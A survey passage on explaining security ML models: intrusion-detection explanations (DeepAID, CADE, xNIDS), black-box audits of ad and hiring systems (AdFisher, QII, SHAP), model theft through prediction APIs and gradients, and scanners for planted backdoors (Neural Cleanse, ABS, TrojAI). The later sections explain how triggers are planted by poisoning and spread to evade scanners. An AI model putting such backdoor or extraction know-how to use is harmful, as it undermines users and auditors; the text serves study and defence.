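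When an analyst marks a DeepAID explanation as "port scan" or "false alarm", a component called the Distiller can store that judgment as a rule and apply it to later alarms with similar explanations. Han and colleagues tested it with the labels in existing datasets instead of real analysts, who would make mistakes and disagree with each other. On data with ten types of attack, Kitsune alone had a false-alarm rate of 8.45%. With the Distiller and rules from ten false alarms, the rate was 0.02% when explanations had five features and 2.2% when they had fifteen. The rate was higher with fifteen because longer explanations led to more conflicts between rules. The comparison with Kitsune is uneven, though, because the Distiller also received 2,000 labelled attacks and Kitsune trains on none.

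### CADE and samples that fit no known family

A classifier with several classes has a similar problem when something new arrives. If it sorts malware into eight known families, it will put a program from a ninth family into one of the eight, possibly with high confidence. The arrival of a new family is a form of concept drift, in which the data a model receives come to differ from the data it trained on. *CADE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) runs alongside a classifier, picks out drifting samples and explains what is new about them. Its explanations are for analysts who decide which samples to investigate and label before retraining.

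CADE first trains an autoencoder with an extra objective. For each pair of training samples at distance d in the compressed space, the objective adds

(1 − y)d² + y · max(0, m − d)²

where y is 0 if the samples belong to the same family and 1 if they don't. The first term pulls members of a family together, and the second pushes different families apart until they are at least m away from each other. The result is a tight cluster for each family. CADE then measures how far a new sample is from the centre of each cluster, relative to how spread out that cluster is. A sample that is an outlier for every family counts as drifting.

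To explain a drifting sample, CADE takes the family with the nearest centre and the training sample closest to that centre. It looks for a small set of features that, when copied from this training sample into the drifting one, bring the drifting sample as close to the centre as possible. Unlike DeepAID, it doesn't require the altered sample to pass as normal. Yang and colleagues argued that drifting samples can be so far from any family that small changes rarely carry them across the boundary, and without crossings, a method that learns only from them gets no signal. CADE uses the distance to the centre because it changes with every useful swap, even if the sample doesn't cross the boundary.

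They tested the explanations on an Android malware family and a type of network attack that they had kept out of the training data.

| | Android malware | Network attack |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the data | 1,340 | 83 |
| Average features per explanation | 44.7 | 16.2 |
| Average distance to the centre before swapping | 5.363 | 11.715 |
| Average distance after swapping | 0.065 | 2.349 |
| Samples that no longer count as drifting | 97.64% | 1.41% |

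On the Android data, the explanations account for nearly all of the drift. On the network data, they remove 80% of the distance, but almost every sample would still count as drifting even after an analyst had considered every listed feature. Copying every differing feature from the typical family member would make the sample identical to it, so part of this shortfall comes from keeping the explanation short. An analyst can still learn from an incomplete list if it is clearly labeled as incomplete.

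One Android explanation compared a program from the FakeDoc family with its nearest known family, GingerMaster. Of the 42 features in the explanation, 27 were present in the program, and many concerned reading, writing and sending text messages. These features make sense because published reports say FakeDoc signs victims up for paid services by text message. The list also included Bluetooth and Wi-Fi permissions that Yang and colleagues did not connect to this behaviour. An analyst would have to sort through the whole list, which is reasonable for a new malware family but not for each of a thousand daily alarms.

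### xNIDS and automatic blocking

Neither DeepAID nor CADE shows an operator how to respond. For example, an unusual average packet length can't go into a firewall rule, which needs something like an address, a port or a protocol. In *xNIDS* (USENIX Security 2023), Wei, Li and colleagues tried to turn the explanation of an alarm into a rule that blocks the attack.

They also wanted to include the traffic that came before the alarm. A scan may use several protocols, for instance, but the packet that triggers the alarm uses only one. In their datasets, the latest input alone contained too little information to explain 26% to 36% of the anomalies.

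xNIDS therefore starts by finding out how much history the detector needs. It runs the detector on a limited number of past inputs and compares the score with the original. If the scores differ by 0.01 or more, it doubles the number of inputs, and if they are closer than that, it halves it. It then tries removing individual hosts and protocols and leaves them out if the score hardly changes. Next, like LIME, it makes altered copies of the remaining inputs and fits a linear model to the detector's scores, with more copies based on recent inputs than on old ones.

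The linear model groups related features, such as the fields of a TCP header. A penalty called the sparse group lasso removes whole groups that contribute little, then individual features from the remaining groups. This suits network data better than LEMNA's assumption that neighbouring features matter equally, because TCP and UDP features may be next to each other even though a packet uses only one of the two protocols.

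Finally, xNIDS writes the rule. In one example, the important features were the TCP protocol, the flag that opens a TCP connection, and the address 157.240.14.35. Most of the packets shared that address, so xNIDS attributed the attack to a single machine. By default, xNIDS would have blocked only that flow of traffic, because only one protocol was involved. But the operator had chosen the "aggressive" setting, so the rule blocked the whole machine for 600 seconds. Operators can also exempt critical services from blocking.

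Wei and colleagues compared xNIDS with LIME, SHAP, LEMNA, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation on four detectors, and xNIDS had the best fidelity and sparsity on all four. They criticised DeepAID for treating features as independent and CADE for its 1.41% result, but tested neither. They could have compared xNIDS with DeepAID directly, since both explain Kitsune.

Explanations usually took less than a second, and writing a rule took about 25 milliseconds more. The cautious setting, which blocks only individual flows, stopped 74.28% of malicious traffic and 0.32% of harmless traffic on average. The middle setting stopped 95.72% of malicious traffic and 1.46% of harmless traffic. In the example with a million events, the middle setting would block about 14,600 harmless events to stop nine or ten attacks. The real number would probably be lower, since Wei and colleagues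 measured the rate in recordings with a lot of attack traffic while blocking rules were active. After they used the explanations to diagnose errors and retrain the detectors, both settings blocked less than 0.04% of harmless traffic, or fewer than 400 events in a million.

One of their results shows that a specific rule can reduce the harm from a false alarm without preventing the alarm. Infected devices also send harmless traffic, and the detector wrongly flagged 137,583 samples of it. The original rules blocked 136,425 of these. When the rules covered only the malicious flows, the detector still flagged all 137,583 samples, but the rules blocked none of them.

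Automatic blocking gives attackers a new opportunity, because someone who can forge a source address might get xNIDS to block an innocent machine. The operator's list of exemptions protects only the services listed.

### What analysts do with explanations

None of these three evaluations measured real analysts' decisions. Han and colleagues used dataset labels as feedback, and Yang and colleagues simulated an analyst who works down a ranked list and always judges correctly. Wei and colleagues wrote out what operators would understand from two explanations but did not report that any operators took part.

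Security researchers often don't test explanations on the people meant to use them. Nadeem and colleagues classified 75 studies and found that 58% aimed to help the users of a model, but only 14% included a user study, with a median of eight participants. In many others, the researchers interpreted a few explanations themselves, which makes it easy to pick the ones that worked. Even simple tools can be hard to use. In one study they reviewed, analysts needed a full day to get used to a display that plotted reconstruction errors and listed the top anomalies.

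Nadeem and colleagues also found 17 studies that never specified who the explanations were for, and six, including LEMNA and DeepAID, that treated the model's users and its designers as the same people. The distinction matters in DeepAID's best example, where an analyst could see that a correlation of 10²⁸ was absurd and dismiss the alarm, but only someone who could change Kitsune's code could fix the bug. In many organisations these people work in different departments, or the detector comes from another company.

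Mink and colleagues interviewed practitioners who gave up on tools because of false positives. For such practitioners, an explanation is worth having if it helps them dismiss false alarms faster. It may not reduce the number they have to review, since Nadeem and colleagues note that some analysts are contractually required to review every alert. Where there is no such requirement, grouping alerts may help more than shortening each explanation. Nadeem and colleagues describe a system by van Ede and colleagues that clusters related alerts, so that analysts only have to examine outliers and a sample from each cluster.

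An explanation also has to use concepts that analysts work with. Kumar and Thing (2026), in *Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, introduced EXP-SEC, a framework designed to match explanations of alerts to analysts' knowledge of the field. Such an explanation can still lack the fact needed to judge the alert, as when a language model kept reporting nightly backups as data theft.

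There is little controlled evidence that explanations make analysts faster or more accurate. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (Mendes and Rios, 2023) reviews 36 papers and mentions one experiment in which a decision aid reduced missed threats by 25%. The aid learned from examples of experts' decisions and gave non-experts both suggestions and explanations, so the suggestions alone might have produced the whole improvement.

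Some analysts already use language models every day, and the explanations these models write need a controlled test too. A useful experiment would give analysts the same alarms with a correct explanation, with a plausible but wrong one, and with none, and measure their errors and how long they take. It would also need a realistic share of false alarms. A participant who believes every explanation of an attack would be right half the time if half the alarms were real, but only once in 100 times at the rate in the example above.

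## Auditing a system that can only be queried

Analysts usually work for the organisation that runs the detector, but journalists and regulators are outsiders. If they want to know why a web service shows an advertisement to one person but not another, they can't inspect the model's weights or training data, and the company often won't help. They can only use the service and record what it shows them. In 2014 and 2015, privacy and security researchers began doing this in controlled experiments with invented users, random assignment and significance tests.

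### Experiments on online advertising

*XRay* (Lécuyer, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2014) tries to identify which email in a Gmail account triggered a particular ad. The tool sets up shadow accounts, each with a different subset of the emails, and compares the ads they receive. If an ad appears in many accounts that contain a certain email and never in accounts without it, that email probably triggered the ad.

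Testing every subset of 20 emails to find which ones trigger an ad would take about a million accounts. If only one email triggers the ad, far fewer are enough. Ten accounts can be combined in 1,024 ways, so each of 1,000 emails could be placed in a different combination of accounts. The combination that shows the ad would then identify the email. Real ads appear irregularly, so XRay needs more accounts than this, but the number still grows only with the logarithm of the number of emails. XRay's precision and recall were 80 to 90% on Gmail, Amazon and YouTube. Gmail doesn't explain its targeting in detail, so the researchers judged by hand which of its matches were correct.

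Largely the same team later wrote that such manual checks are extremely prone to error, and that XRay gave no measure of confidence in any single match. *Sunlight*, which Lecuyer, Spahn and colleagues presented at CCS in 2015, therefore formed hypotheses on one part of the data, tested them on another, and corrected the results for the number of tests. Without the correction, 10,000 unrelated pairs of ads and emails would produce about 500 false findings at the usual 5% significance level. The correction gets stricter as hypotheses are added, so proposing more candidates can leave fewer confirmed findings. Sunlight still found ads that contradicted two of Google's statements about not targeting sensitive or prohibited topics.

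*Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2014) introduced AdFisher, which runs randomised experiments with automated browsers. In one experiment, 1,000 browsers ran in blocks of ten. Half of each block, chosen at random, set their gender to female on Google's ad settings page, and the other half set it to male. All of them then visited 100 employment websites and collected ads from the Times of India. AdFisher trained a classifier on the ads from 900 browsers to predict the gender setting, and the classifier predicted it correctly for 93% of the other 100.

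AdFisher tested whether this could be luck by shuffling the gender labels a million times and counting how often the classifier did at least as well. It shuffled labels only within blocks of browsers that had run at the same time, because ads change over time. The adjusted p-value was below 0.00005.

In May, ads for a coaching service that promised executive jobs paying over $200,000 appeared 1,852 times for the male group and 318 times for the female group. When Datta and colleagues repeated the experiment in July, they found no significant difference between the groups. The coaching ads appeared only 48 times, all for the male group. The first result is strong evidence that the gender setting affected the ads in May, but it depended mostly on one advertiser. The researchers could not tell whether the advertiser or Google was responsible.

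Another of their findings was easier to reproduce. Google showed ads for a rehabilitation centre 3,309 times to browsers that had visited websites about substance abuse, and never to the control group. Google's settings page, which is supposed to show users what Google has inferred about them, stayed empty. The ads appeared again in three further versions of the experiment. The browsers had also visited the centre's own website, so the centre may have been targeting people who had visited its site, but the settings page didn't show that either.

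### Real users and hidden proxies

Testing a system with invented profiles can hide discrimination because a profile contains only what the experimenter puts into it, as Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues explained in *FairTest* (2015). Staples, an office supplies retailer, often offered online discounts to customers within about 20 miles of a rival's store. Customers with low incomes generally lived farther away and so paid more. An experiment that gave a rich and a poor profile the same address would find no difference in price, because the pricing program did not use income.

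FairTest instead uses data about real users to look for strong associations between a program's output and a protected attribute, such as race or income. Some associations exist only in a small part of the population, so FairTest grows a decision tree to find the subgroups where the association is strongest. It then tests the associations in these subgroups on users it had set aside. When Tramèr and colleagues planted ten unfair subgroups in a synthetic population of about a million, FairTest reliably found strong disparities that affected a few hundred people and reported no false ones. It often missed weak disparities in small groups.

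An association can have an innocent explanation. In 1973 data from the University of California, Berkeley, FairTest found that 32% of female applicants and 48% of male applicants were admitted. When it compared only applicants to the same department, the overall difference was no longer significant, and the one department with a significant gap favored women, admitting 85% of them and 63% of men. FairTest can make this comparison only if the analyst thinks to suggest department as a possible explanation. It is also meant for honest developers who have data about their users, which an outsider rarely has.

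AdFisher can show that a program responds to a gender setting, and FairTest can show that men and women get different results. A regulator may need to know both, and also which inputs cause the difference.

### Quantitative Input Influence

*Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2016) proposed a way to measure this. Anupam Datta had also worked on AdFisher. Quantitative Input Influence (QII) doesn't need the model's weights, but it needs more access than a web user has. The auditor must be able to submit any input and see every output, and must also have a dataset of the people the system judges. An agency with legal powers over a lender might get this access.

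The auditor first chooses a quantity of interest Q, such as the share of women a company hires, and measures it on the real data X. The auditor then replaces one input i for every person with a value drawn at random from the whole population, leaves the other inputs alone, and measures Q again. The influence of the input is the difference:

ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ)

Here X₋ᵢUᵢ is the data with random draws Uᵢ in place of input i.

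Datta, Sen and Zick illustrated this with a moving company whose program hires 20% of female applicants. Randomising gender doesn't change the program's decisions, but randomising the ability to lift heavy weights increases the hiring of women. For example, if half of the applicants are women, and 20% of the women and 60% of the men can lift heavy weights, then 40% of all applicants can. If the program hires exactly those who can, randomising this ability gives every applicant a 40% chance of being hired, up from 20% for women. The table counts applicants by their real gender.

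| | Women hired | Men hired | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| Gender randomised | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| Lifting ability randomised | 40% | 40% | 0 points |

For the hiring of women, gender has an influence of 0.20 − 0.20 = 0, and lifting ability has an influence of 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20. The negative value means that women's real lifting ability lowers their chances compared with a lifting ability drawn at random. If Q is the hiring gap between men and women, lifting ability has an influence of 0.40 and accounts for the whole gap. A correlation would show only that gender and hiring are related. The distinction can matter in court, because a US employer may be able to defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

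Datta, Sen and Zick also trained their own classifiers, some to predict high income from census records and others to predict past arrests from a survey of young people. They trained each classifier once with gender as an input and once without. The table shows the results for logistic regression. Influence here is the average probability that randomising a person's gender changes their classification.

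| Classifier | Correlation between gender and output | Influence of gender |
|---|---|---|
| Income, with gender | 0.218 | 0.036 |
| Income, without gender | 0.215 | 0 |
| Arrests, with gender | 0.265 | 0.135 |
| Arrests, without gender | 0.253 | 0 |

The zeros were guaranteed, because changing an input that a classifier never receives can't affect its output. The correlations hardly changed when gender was removed, so they can't show whether a classifier uses it. Removing gender also did little to make the outcomes more equal. An audit that reported only the influence of gender could therefore make a classifier look fair when it still treated men and women very differently.

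Measuring how much randomising each input changes the gap between a classifier's results for men and women can help an auditor find proxies for gender. In an income classifier that received gender as an input, marital status was also acting as a proxy for it. Randomising marital status reduced the gap by 0.09, compared with 0.07 for randomising gender.

Datta, Sen and Zick also tested their measure on a case where they knew the answer. They assigned people to random postcodes and, in some postcodes, automatically rejected everyone in the protected group. As they increased the share of postcodes with this rule, the measured influence of gender rose almost in proportion.

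### Dividing influence among several inputs

Changing one input often has no effect. If a bank approves only older people with high incomes, a young person with a low income will be rejected even if either their age or their income changes. For more than half of the 19,537 people examined in the census data, no single input influenced their classification.

QII therefore also measures the influence of a set of inputs S, by replacing all of them at once with values drawn together:

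ι(S) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ₛUₛ)

The next step is to divide this joint influence among the inputs. Suppose input A has an influence of 0 alone, B has 0.3 alone, and both together have 0.5. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members, adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages the influence each one adds.

| Order | A contributes | B contributes |
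|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, then A | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.4 |

For n inputs, the formula is

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [ι(P ∪ {i}) − ι(P)], over all n! orders

where P is the set of inputs that come before i in the order.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the total. Two inputs that contribute equally to every set must get equal shares. If an input contributes at least as much to every set in one case as in another, its share in the first case must be at least as large. These conditions are sensible for dividing a total, but readers can easily mistake the shares for advice about which inputs to change. In the example, A gets a share of 0.1 even though changing A alone does nothing.

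The census data have 13 inputs, which form 8,192 possible sets, so Datta, Sen and Zick estimated the values by random sampling. The estimation took 7 to 10 seconds for three types of model and 42 minutes for the slowest, a support vector machine.

One report examined why an income classifier placed a man from Vietnam in the low-income group despite his capital gains of over $14,000. Only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 had low incomes, so he might have suspected that his ethnicity was the reason. The report attributed the result mostly to his marital status, family relationship and education. Another report examined why an arrest classifier flagged a man with no history of drug use or smoking, and found that the strongest influences were his race, birth year and gender. Nobody outside the research team judged whether these reports were useful.

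### QII and SHAP

A year later, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, the method that security researchers later compared with LIME and LEMNA. It explains one prediction as a sum:

g(z′) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ′

Here zᵢ′ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if not, φ₀ is the model's average output, and φᵢ is the feature's Shapley value. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods, including LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation and QII, produce explanations of this form. They also proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions similar to those used for QII.

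For a single prediction, QII and the usual version of SHAP give the same answer. QII starts with the person's real values and randomises more and more of them, while SHAP starts with the average output and fills in more and more of the real values. Each order in one method reverses an order in the other, so the averages over all orders are equal. Lundberg and Lee wrote that QII's procedure can be used to estimate SHAP values if the features are treated as independent.

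They contributed a faster way to estimate them. Kernel SHAP uses the same kind of regression as LIME but weights each altered copy by

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)]

where M is the number of features, k is the number the copy keeps, and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. With these weights, the coefficients of the regression are Shapley values. Copies that keep almost all or almost none of the features count most, because they come closest to showing what one feature does by itself.

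Others had explained models with Shapley values before either team did. Lipovetsky and Conklin used them for linear regression in 2001, with a method that requires retraining the model on every subset of features. Štrumbelj and Konenko later used random sampling to avoid the retraining. Datta, Sen and Zick cited neither work and came to the Shapley value from the study of voting power. Datta, Datta and colleagues had drawn on the same field in their 2015 paper, *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*, but arrived at a different measure, which counts how often changing a single feature changes the outcome. If every feature has two possible values and the data cover every combination, it matches the Banzhaf index, another measure of voting power.

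Lundberg and Lee's preliminary paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), cites both earlier works but not QII. SHAP therefore probably developed from the older statistical research, and the security researchers arrived at nearly the same method independently. They added a way to apply it to audits, using quantities that concern whole groups, such as a hiring gap.

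### People who could not exist

Replacing inputs at random can create records of people who could not exist. The census data record education twice, as a label and as a number. If the auditor randomises only the label, a person can have a doctorate according to one field and have left school in the 11th grade according to the other. The classifier's output for such a record may be arbitrary. Mohseni and colleagues made the same objection to mixed malware files in SHAP.

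This may have affected some of the QII results. The census data include both marital status and a relationship field with values such as "husband" and "wife". Randomising marital status reduced the gap between men and women by 0.09, but randomising relationship increased it by 0.09. These opposite effects are odd because the two fields contain such similar information. The way the classifier treats husbands who have never married may partly explain them.

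An audit has to break the link between inputs to find out which one the program uses. Lundberg and Lee's formal definition of SHAP, the conditional version, keeps the link, so it can credit inputs that the program ignores. Suppose a moving company's program ignores gender and rejects a woman because she can't lift heavy weights. Adding her gender before her lifting ability lowers the expected output from 0.4 to 0.2. Adding it afterward changes nothing, because the output is already 0. On average, gender gets −0.1 and lifting ability gets the remaining −0.3. If the audit replaces inputs at random instead, gender gets 0 and lifting ability gets −0.4.

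This is a good reply if the auditor wants to know whether a program uses an input at all. If changing gender sometimes changes the output, the program uses gender, even if some of the people in the test couldn't exist. The reply is weaker if the auditor wants to know how much the input matters, because the result is an average that includes impossible people. Drawing related inputs together, as QII does for sets, solves part of the problem. The two education fields would then agree, though they might still not fit the person's age. Impossible people also make it easier for a dishonest system to recognise an audit.

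### Copying the model

With enough queries, an auditor can build a copy of the model and examine the copy instead. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), by Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, treats such copying as theft.

The simplest case is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability p. If the service returns the exact probability, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = w · x + b

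The copier knows the input x and the returned probability p, so every query gives a linear equation for the unknown weights w and the constant b. A model with 135 features has 136 unknowns, and 136 suitable queries are enough to find them all. If the service returns only a yes or no, each answer contains much less information, so the copier needs more queries. Neural networks don't reduce to such a simple set of equations, so the usual approach is to collect many of the network's answers and train a new network to reproduce them.

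Warnecke and colleagues tested whether explanations of a copied model match those of the original. They copied the Android detector Drebin+ and the PDF detector Mimicus+, which each have two hidden layers, using networks with one, two and three layers. They explained the originals and the copies with layer-wise relevance propagation. On Drebin+, the copies shared about 70% of their top ten features with the original. On Mimicus+, the overlap was about 55%, so four or five of the ten features an auditor saw would not be in the original's top ten.

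Warnecke and colleagues concluded that explaining a copy of the model works better than using a black-box method such as LIME on the original, because the black-box explanations overlapped less with the other explanations. But LIME and relevance propagation can disagree even about the same network, so a lower overlap doesn't prove that LIME is less accurate. A more direct test, which they did not report, would be to delete the features that the copy's explanation ranks highest and see whether the original's score falls.

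The copies of Drebin+ agreed with one another more than with the original, at about 0.85. An auditor who trains several copies and finds that their explanations agree could therefore become too confident. Similar verdicts don't guarantee that a copy works like the original either. The tree that Jacobs and colleagues fitted to a VPN classifier matched all the classifier's test verdicts but missed the classifier's other shortcuts. A copy can also only learn from behaviour that the queries bring out.

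### What explanations give away

Warnecke and colleagues assumed that the auditor could send unlimited queries. A company worried about theft will limit queries, which also limits what an auditor can learn.

Explanations make a model easier to steal. For logistic regression, the gradient of the probability p with respect to the inputs is p(1 − p)w, where w is the vector of weights. Anyone who receives both p and the gradient can divide the gradient by p(1 − p) to get w, then calculate the bias b from p. This takes one query instead of the 136 needed without the gradient. Many neural networks are made up of linear pieces, and a gradient reveals the slope of an entire piece. An attacker with a good copy of a malware detector can test ways to evade it without sending the real detector any files.

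Explanations can also reveal training data. CADE explains an unusual program by comparing it with a real program from the training set, so the explanation discloses some of that program's features. This is harmless if the training set is public but may be harmful if the files came from customers. Gradient-based explanations can leak information less directly, because models often fit their training examples more closely than new ones and this can affect the gradients. Someone who already has a person's record might use an explanation to guess whether the model was trained on it. If the model was trained on a clinic's patients, a correct guess that the record was included reveals that the person was a patient there.

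Datta, Sen and Zick addressed part of this problem with differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to a report that it would look almost the same with or without any one person's record. For most of their influence measures, one record can change the result by at most 2 divided by the number of people in the dataset, so very little noise is needed when the dataset covers tens of thousands of people.

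An audit that measures the gap between a group and everyone else is noisier, and so less reliable, when the group is small. Datta, Sen and Zick considered a result useless if the noise was greater than 0.005. They reported a 13% chance of this for a racial group of 271 people and 8% for one of 311, but practically no chance for the 10,771 women. The formula in their paper implies much higher chances for the two small groups, about 51% and 46%.

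This protection covers only the people whose records the auditor uses to calculate the report. The calculations treat the classifier as fixed, so they don't limit what an explanation can reveal about the people in its training data. Protecting those people requires a separate measure, such as training the classifier with differential privacy.

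## Searching a model for planted behaviour

Queries and explanations show only what a model does on the inputs tested, so they can miss behaviour hidden on purpose. A backdoor is such behaviour, planted in a model and set off by an input pattern called a trigger. For example, a face-recognition model with a backdoor might work normally until a person wearing a particular sticker appears, and then identify that person as the company's director.

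The attacker could be a contractor who trained the model or a stranger who posted a supposedly improved version online. The user has the model and some ordinary test data but doesn't know whether there is a trigger or what it is. Starting in 2019, security researchers built scanners that search the model itself for a trigger.

### Why test accuracy misses a backdoor

The simplest way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. The attacker stamps the trigger on some of the training images, changes their labels to a target label and trains the model as usual. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues did this to four image classifiers. Their trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner, covering 1 to 2% of the image.

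| Task | Accuracy of clean model | Accuracy of infected model | Triggered images given the target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.88% | 98.54% | 99.90% |
| Traffic signs | 96.83% | 96.51% | 97.40% |
| Faces of 1,283 people | 98.14% | 97.50% | 97.20% |
| Faces of 65 people | 98.31% | 95.69% | 97.03% |

The infected models do almost as well as the clean ones because the test images don't contain the trigger. Even the largest loss, 2.62 percentage points, would be hard to notice without a clean version for comparison. Testing on additional ordinary images wouldn't help.

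Explaining individual predictions has the same weakness, because an explanation can't highlight a trigger that isn't in the image. Wang and colleagues mentioned LIME in their conference slides and then asked about untested samples.

### Neural Cleanse and the smallest change

A backdoor can be found because it has to work on almost any input. Making a model label every picture of a stop sign, a speed limit sign or a yield sign as the same fourth sign normally takes a large change to the pictures. If the model has a backdoor, a few white pixels are enough. Neural Cleanse therefore calculates, for each label, the smallest change that makes the model assign that label to all inputs, and looks for a label whose change is unusually small.

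It describes a change by a pattern Δ, which gives the new colours, and a mask m, which gives each pixel a value from 0 (unchanged) to 1 (completely replaced). The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For each possible target label t, Neural Cleanse uses gradients to search for the pattern and mask that minimise

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ Σ|mᵢ|, over a set of clean images x

The first term is the classification error, which is small when the network f assigns the altered images to t. The second is the size of the mask, so a 4 × 4 square of fully replaced pixels has size 16. Wang and colleagues adjusted the weight λ during the search so that f still assigned more than 99% of the altered images to t.

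To decide whether a mask is unusually small, they used the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. The anomaly index of a label with mask size s is

|s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations if the sizes follow a normal distribution. Suppose a model has seven labels with mask sizes 15, 58, 64, 70, 74, 80 and 92. The median is 70, the distances from it are 55, 12, 6, 0, 4, 10 and 22, and their median is 10. The label with size 15 has an index of 55 / 14.826 = 3.7, and the label with size 92 has an index of 1.5. Neural Cleanse flags a label only if its mask is small and its index is above 2, so it flags only the label with size 15.

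Wang and colleagues tested six infected models. They had infected four themselves, and another team had infected the other two, both face-recognition models, with triggers designed to excite particular neurons. All six had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. Neural Cleanse also flagged the right label every time, but in the model with 1,283 faces it flagged 23 uninfected labels as well. If the sizes followed a normal distribution, about 29 labels would fall that far below the median by chance, so 23 is not surprising. The clean version of this model had none, which is more surprising.

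The recovered triggers looked much like the real ones in the four models that Wang and colleagues had infected. In the other two models, they were in a different part of the image and less than a sixth of the size. A scanner can therefore find a way to set off a backdoor without finding the attacker's trigger, which is enough to detect the backdoor but may not be enough to remove it. In one of these two models, Wang and colleagues switched off the 30% of neurons in one layer that responded most to the recovered trigger. The recovered trigger's success rate dropped to 10.1%, but the attacker's trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

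It worked better to stamp the recovered trigger on some clean images, keep their correct labels and briefly retrain each model on them. The original trigger then worked at most 6.7% of the time in any of the six models.

On the traffic-sign classifier, detection depended on a backdoor's mask being unusually small compared with the other labels' masks. This was no longer the case once the trigger was larger than 14 × 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. Detection also became very difficult when more than 8 of the 43 labels had their own backdoors, because the small masks were no longer outliers. The search still recovered those triggers, so a person looking at the masks could have become suspicious.

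### ABS and the stimulated neuron

Neural Cleanse uses the network's gradients but does not examine what its neurons do. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) looks for the neurons that carry the backdoor. The name stands for artificial brain stimulation, after the practice of applying a current to part of a brain and observing the effect.

ABS runs the network on a clean image and records the value of every neuron. It then picks one neuron, holds the others in its layer at their recorded values, and tries a range of values for that neuron. For each value, it computes the later layers and records the score of every label. In Liu and colleagues' illustration, a neuron has a value of 20 on an ordinary image of an airplane. When ABS raises it to about 70, the score for "car" jumps from 0.1 to 1.2 and the network's prediction changes.

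This test is causal because it changes only the neuron. A correlation between a neuron and a label, by contrast, might exist because both depend on the same part of the image. Mainstream interpretability researchers also came to rely on changing internal values and watching the output.

Many harmless neurons raise a label's score too, because they detect a real feature of that class. ABS filters these out by repeating the test on images of other classes and keeping the smallest increase for each label, since a backdoor should work on all of these images. It then subtracts the second-largest of these increases from the largest. Suppose one neuron raises "airplane" by at least 9 and "ship" by at least 8, while another raises "airplane" by at least 7 and no other label by more than 1. The differences are 1 and 6, so ABS ranks the second neuron higher, although the first has the stronger effect.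 The first probably detects something airplanes and ships have in common.

Setting a neuron by hand can also put the network in a state that no image would produce, much as deleting features can create a program that could not exist. ABS therefore searches for a real trigger for each of the ten best candidates, in the form of a small patch that drives the neuron to the suspicious value and disturbs the rest of the layer as little as possible. The model's score is the share of clean images that the best patch makes the model classify as the target label.

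Liu and colleagues used ABS to scan 177 infected and 144 clean models, far more than earlier studies, with only one clean image per label. Infected models mostly scored 90 to 100%. The lowest score, 77%, was for a traffic-sign detector whose trigger was a picture of a bomb, and the comparable clean model scored 5%. ABS also found triggers that were not patches, such as an Instagram filter applied to the whole photograph.

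The separation was narrower on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, where some clean models scored 80%. With one image per label, each score depends on at most ten images, so the difference between 80% and 90% may be a single image. Some of the "triggers" that ABS built for clean models looked like antlers and made the models classify other pictures as deer. Most deer in CIFAR-10 have antlers, and the models relied on antlers so heavily that they worked like a planted backdoor.

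ABS did much better than Neural Cleanse in Liu and colleagues' comparison. For one CIFAR-10 network, they reported 100% for ABS on triggers in the pixels, against 7% for Neural Cleanse with one image per label and 73% with the full training set. But the Neural Cleanse figures are the share of infected models in which it flagged the right label, while the ABS figure is the average score of the infected models, which isn't a detection rate and doesn't reflect clean models with high scores. The tests also included faint patterns blended into the image, whereas Neural Cleanse had been tested on patches. The evidence that ABS needs fewer images is still strong. ABS was also faster, taking 26 minutes on one large traffic-sign network, compared with 14 hours for Neural Cleanse.

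Liu and colleagues also scanned 30 models from a public collection. One, which estimates people's ages, scored 88%, while no other age model scored above 57%. The patch ABS built for it made the model assign 88.1% of a larger set of test images to the 25 to 32 age group. They called the model "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty", but a scan can't determine whether someone planted the behaviour or the model is just faulty.

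ABS assumes that stimulating a single neuron is enough to reveal the backdoor. An attacker who knows this can try to spread the behaviour over many neurons. Liu and colleagues tried three versions of this attack, each of which penalised unusual neuron values during training. ABS still found every backdoor after they increased the number of candidates from 10 to 40. This is a useful adaptive evaluation, but the same people designed the attacks and the defence. Wang and colleagues had found that the 1% of neurons in one layer that responded most to a trigger were enough to set off the backdoor, yet they had to switch off nearly 30% of the layer to disable it in the traffic-sign model. Backdoors can therefore have many redundant routes through a network, which helps a scanner that needs to find only one of them but makes removal harder.

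### TrojAI

In 2019 the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) announced TrojAI, a programme to develop and test such scanners. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of competitive rounds run with the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In a typical round, research teams submitted scanners, and the organisers ran them on clean and infected models that the teams had not seen. This avoids a weakness of most scanner papers, in which the same people choose the backdoors and build the tool that finds them.

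The first rounds used image classifiers. Later rounds used text classifiers, object detectors, game-playing agents and language models. Two rounds used the kinds of detector that security researchers had been trying to explain, one for malicious PDF files and one for traffic between infected machines and their controllers.

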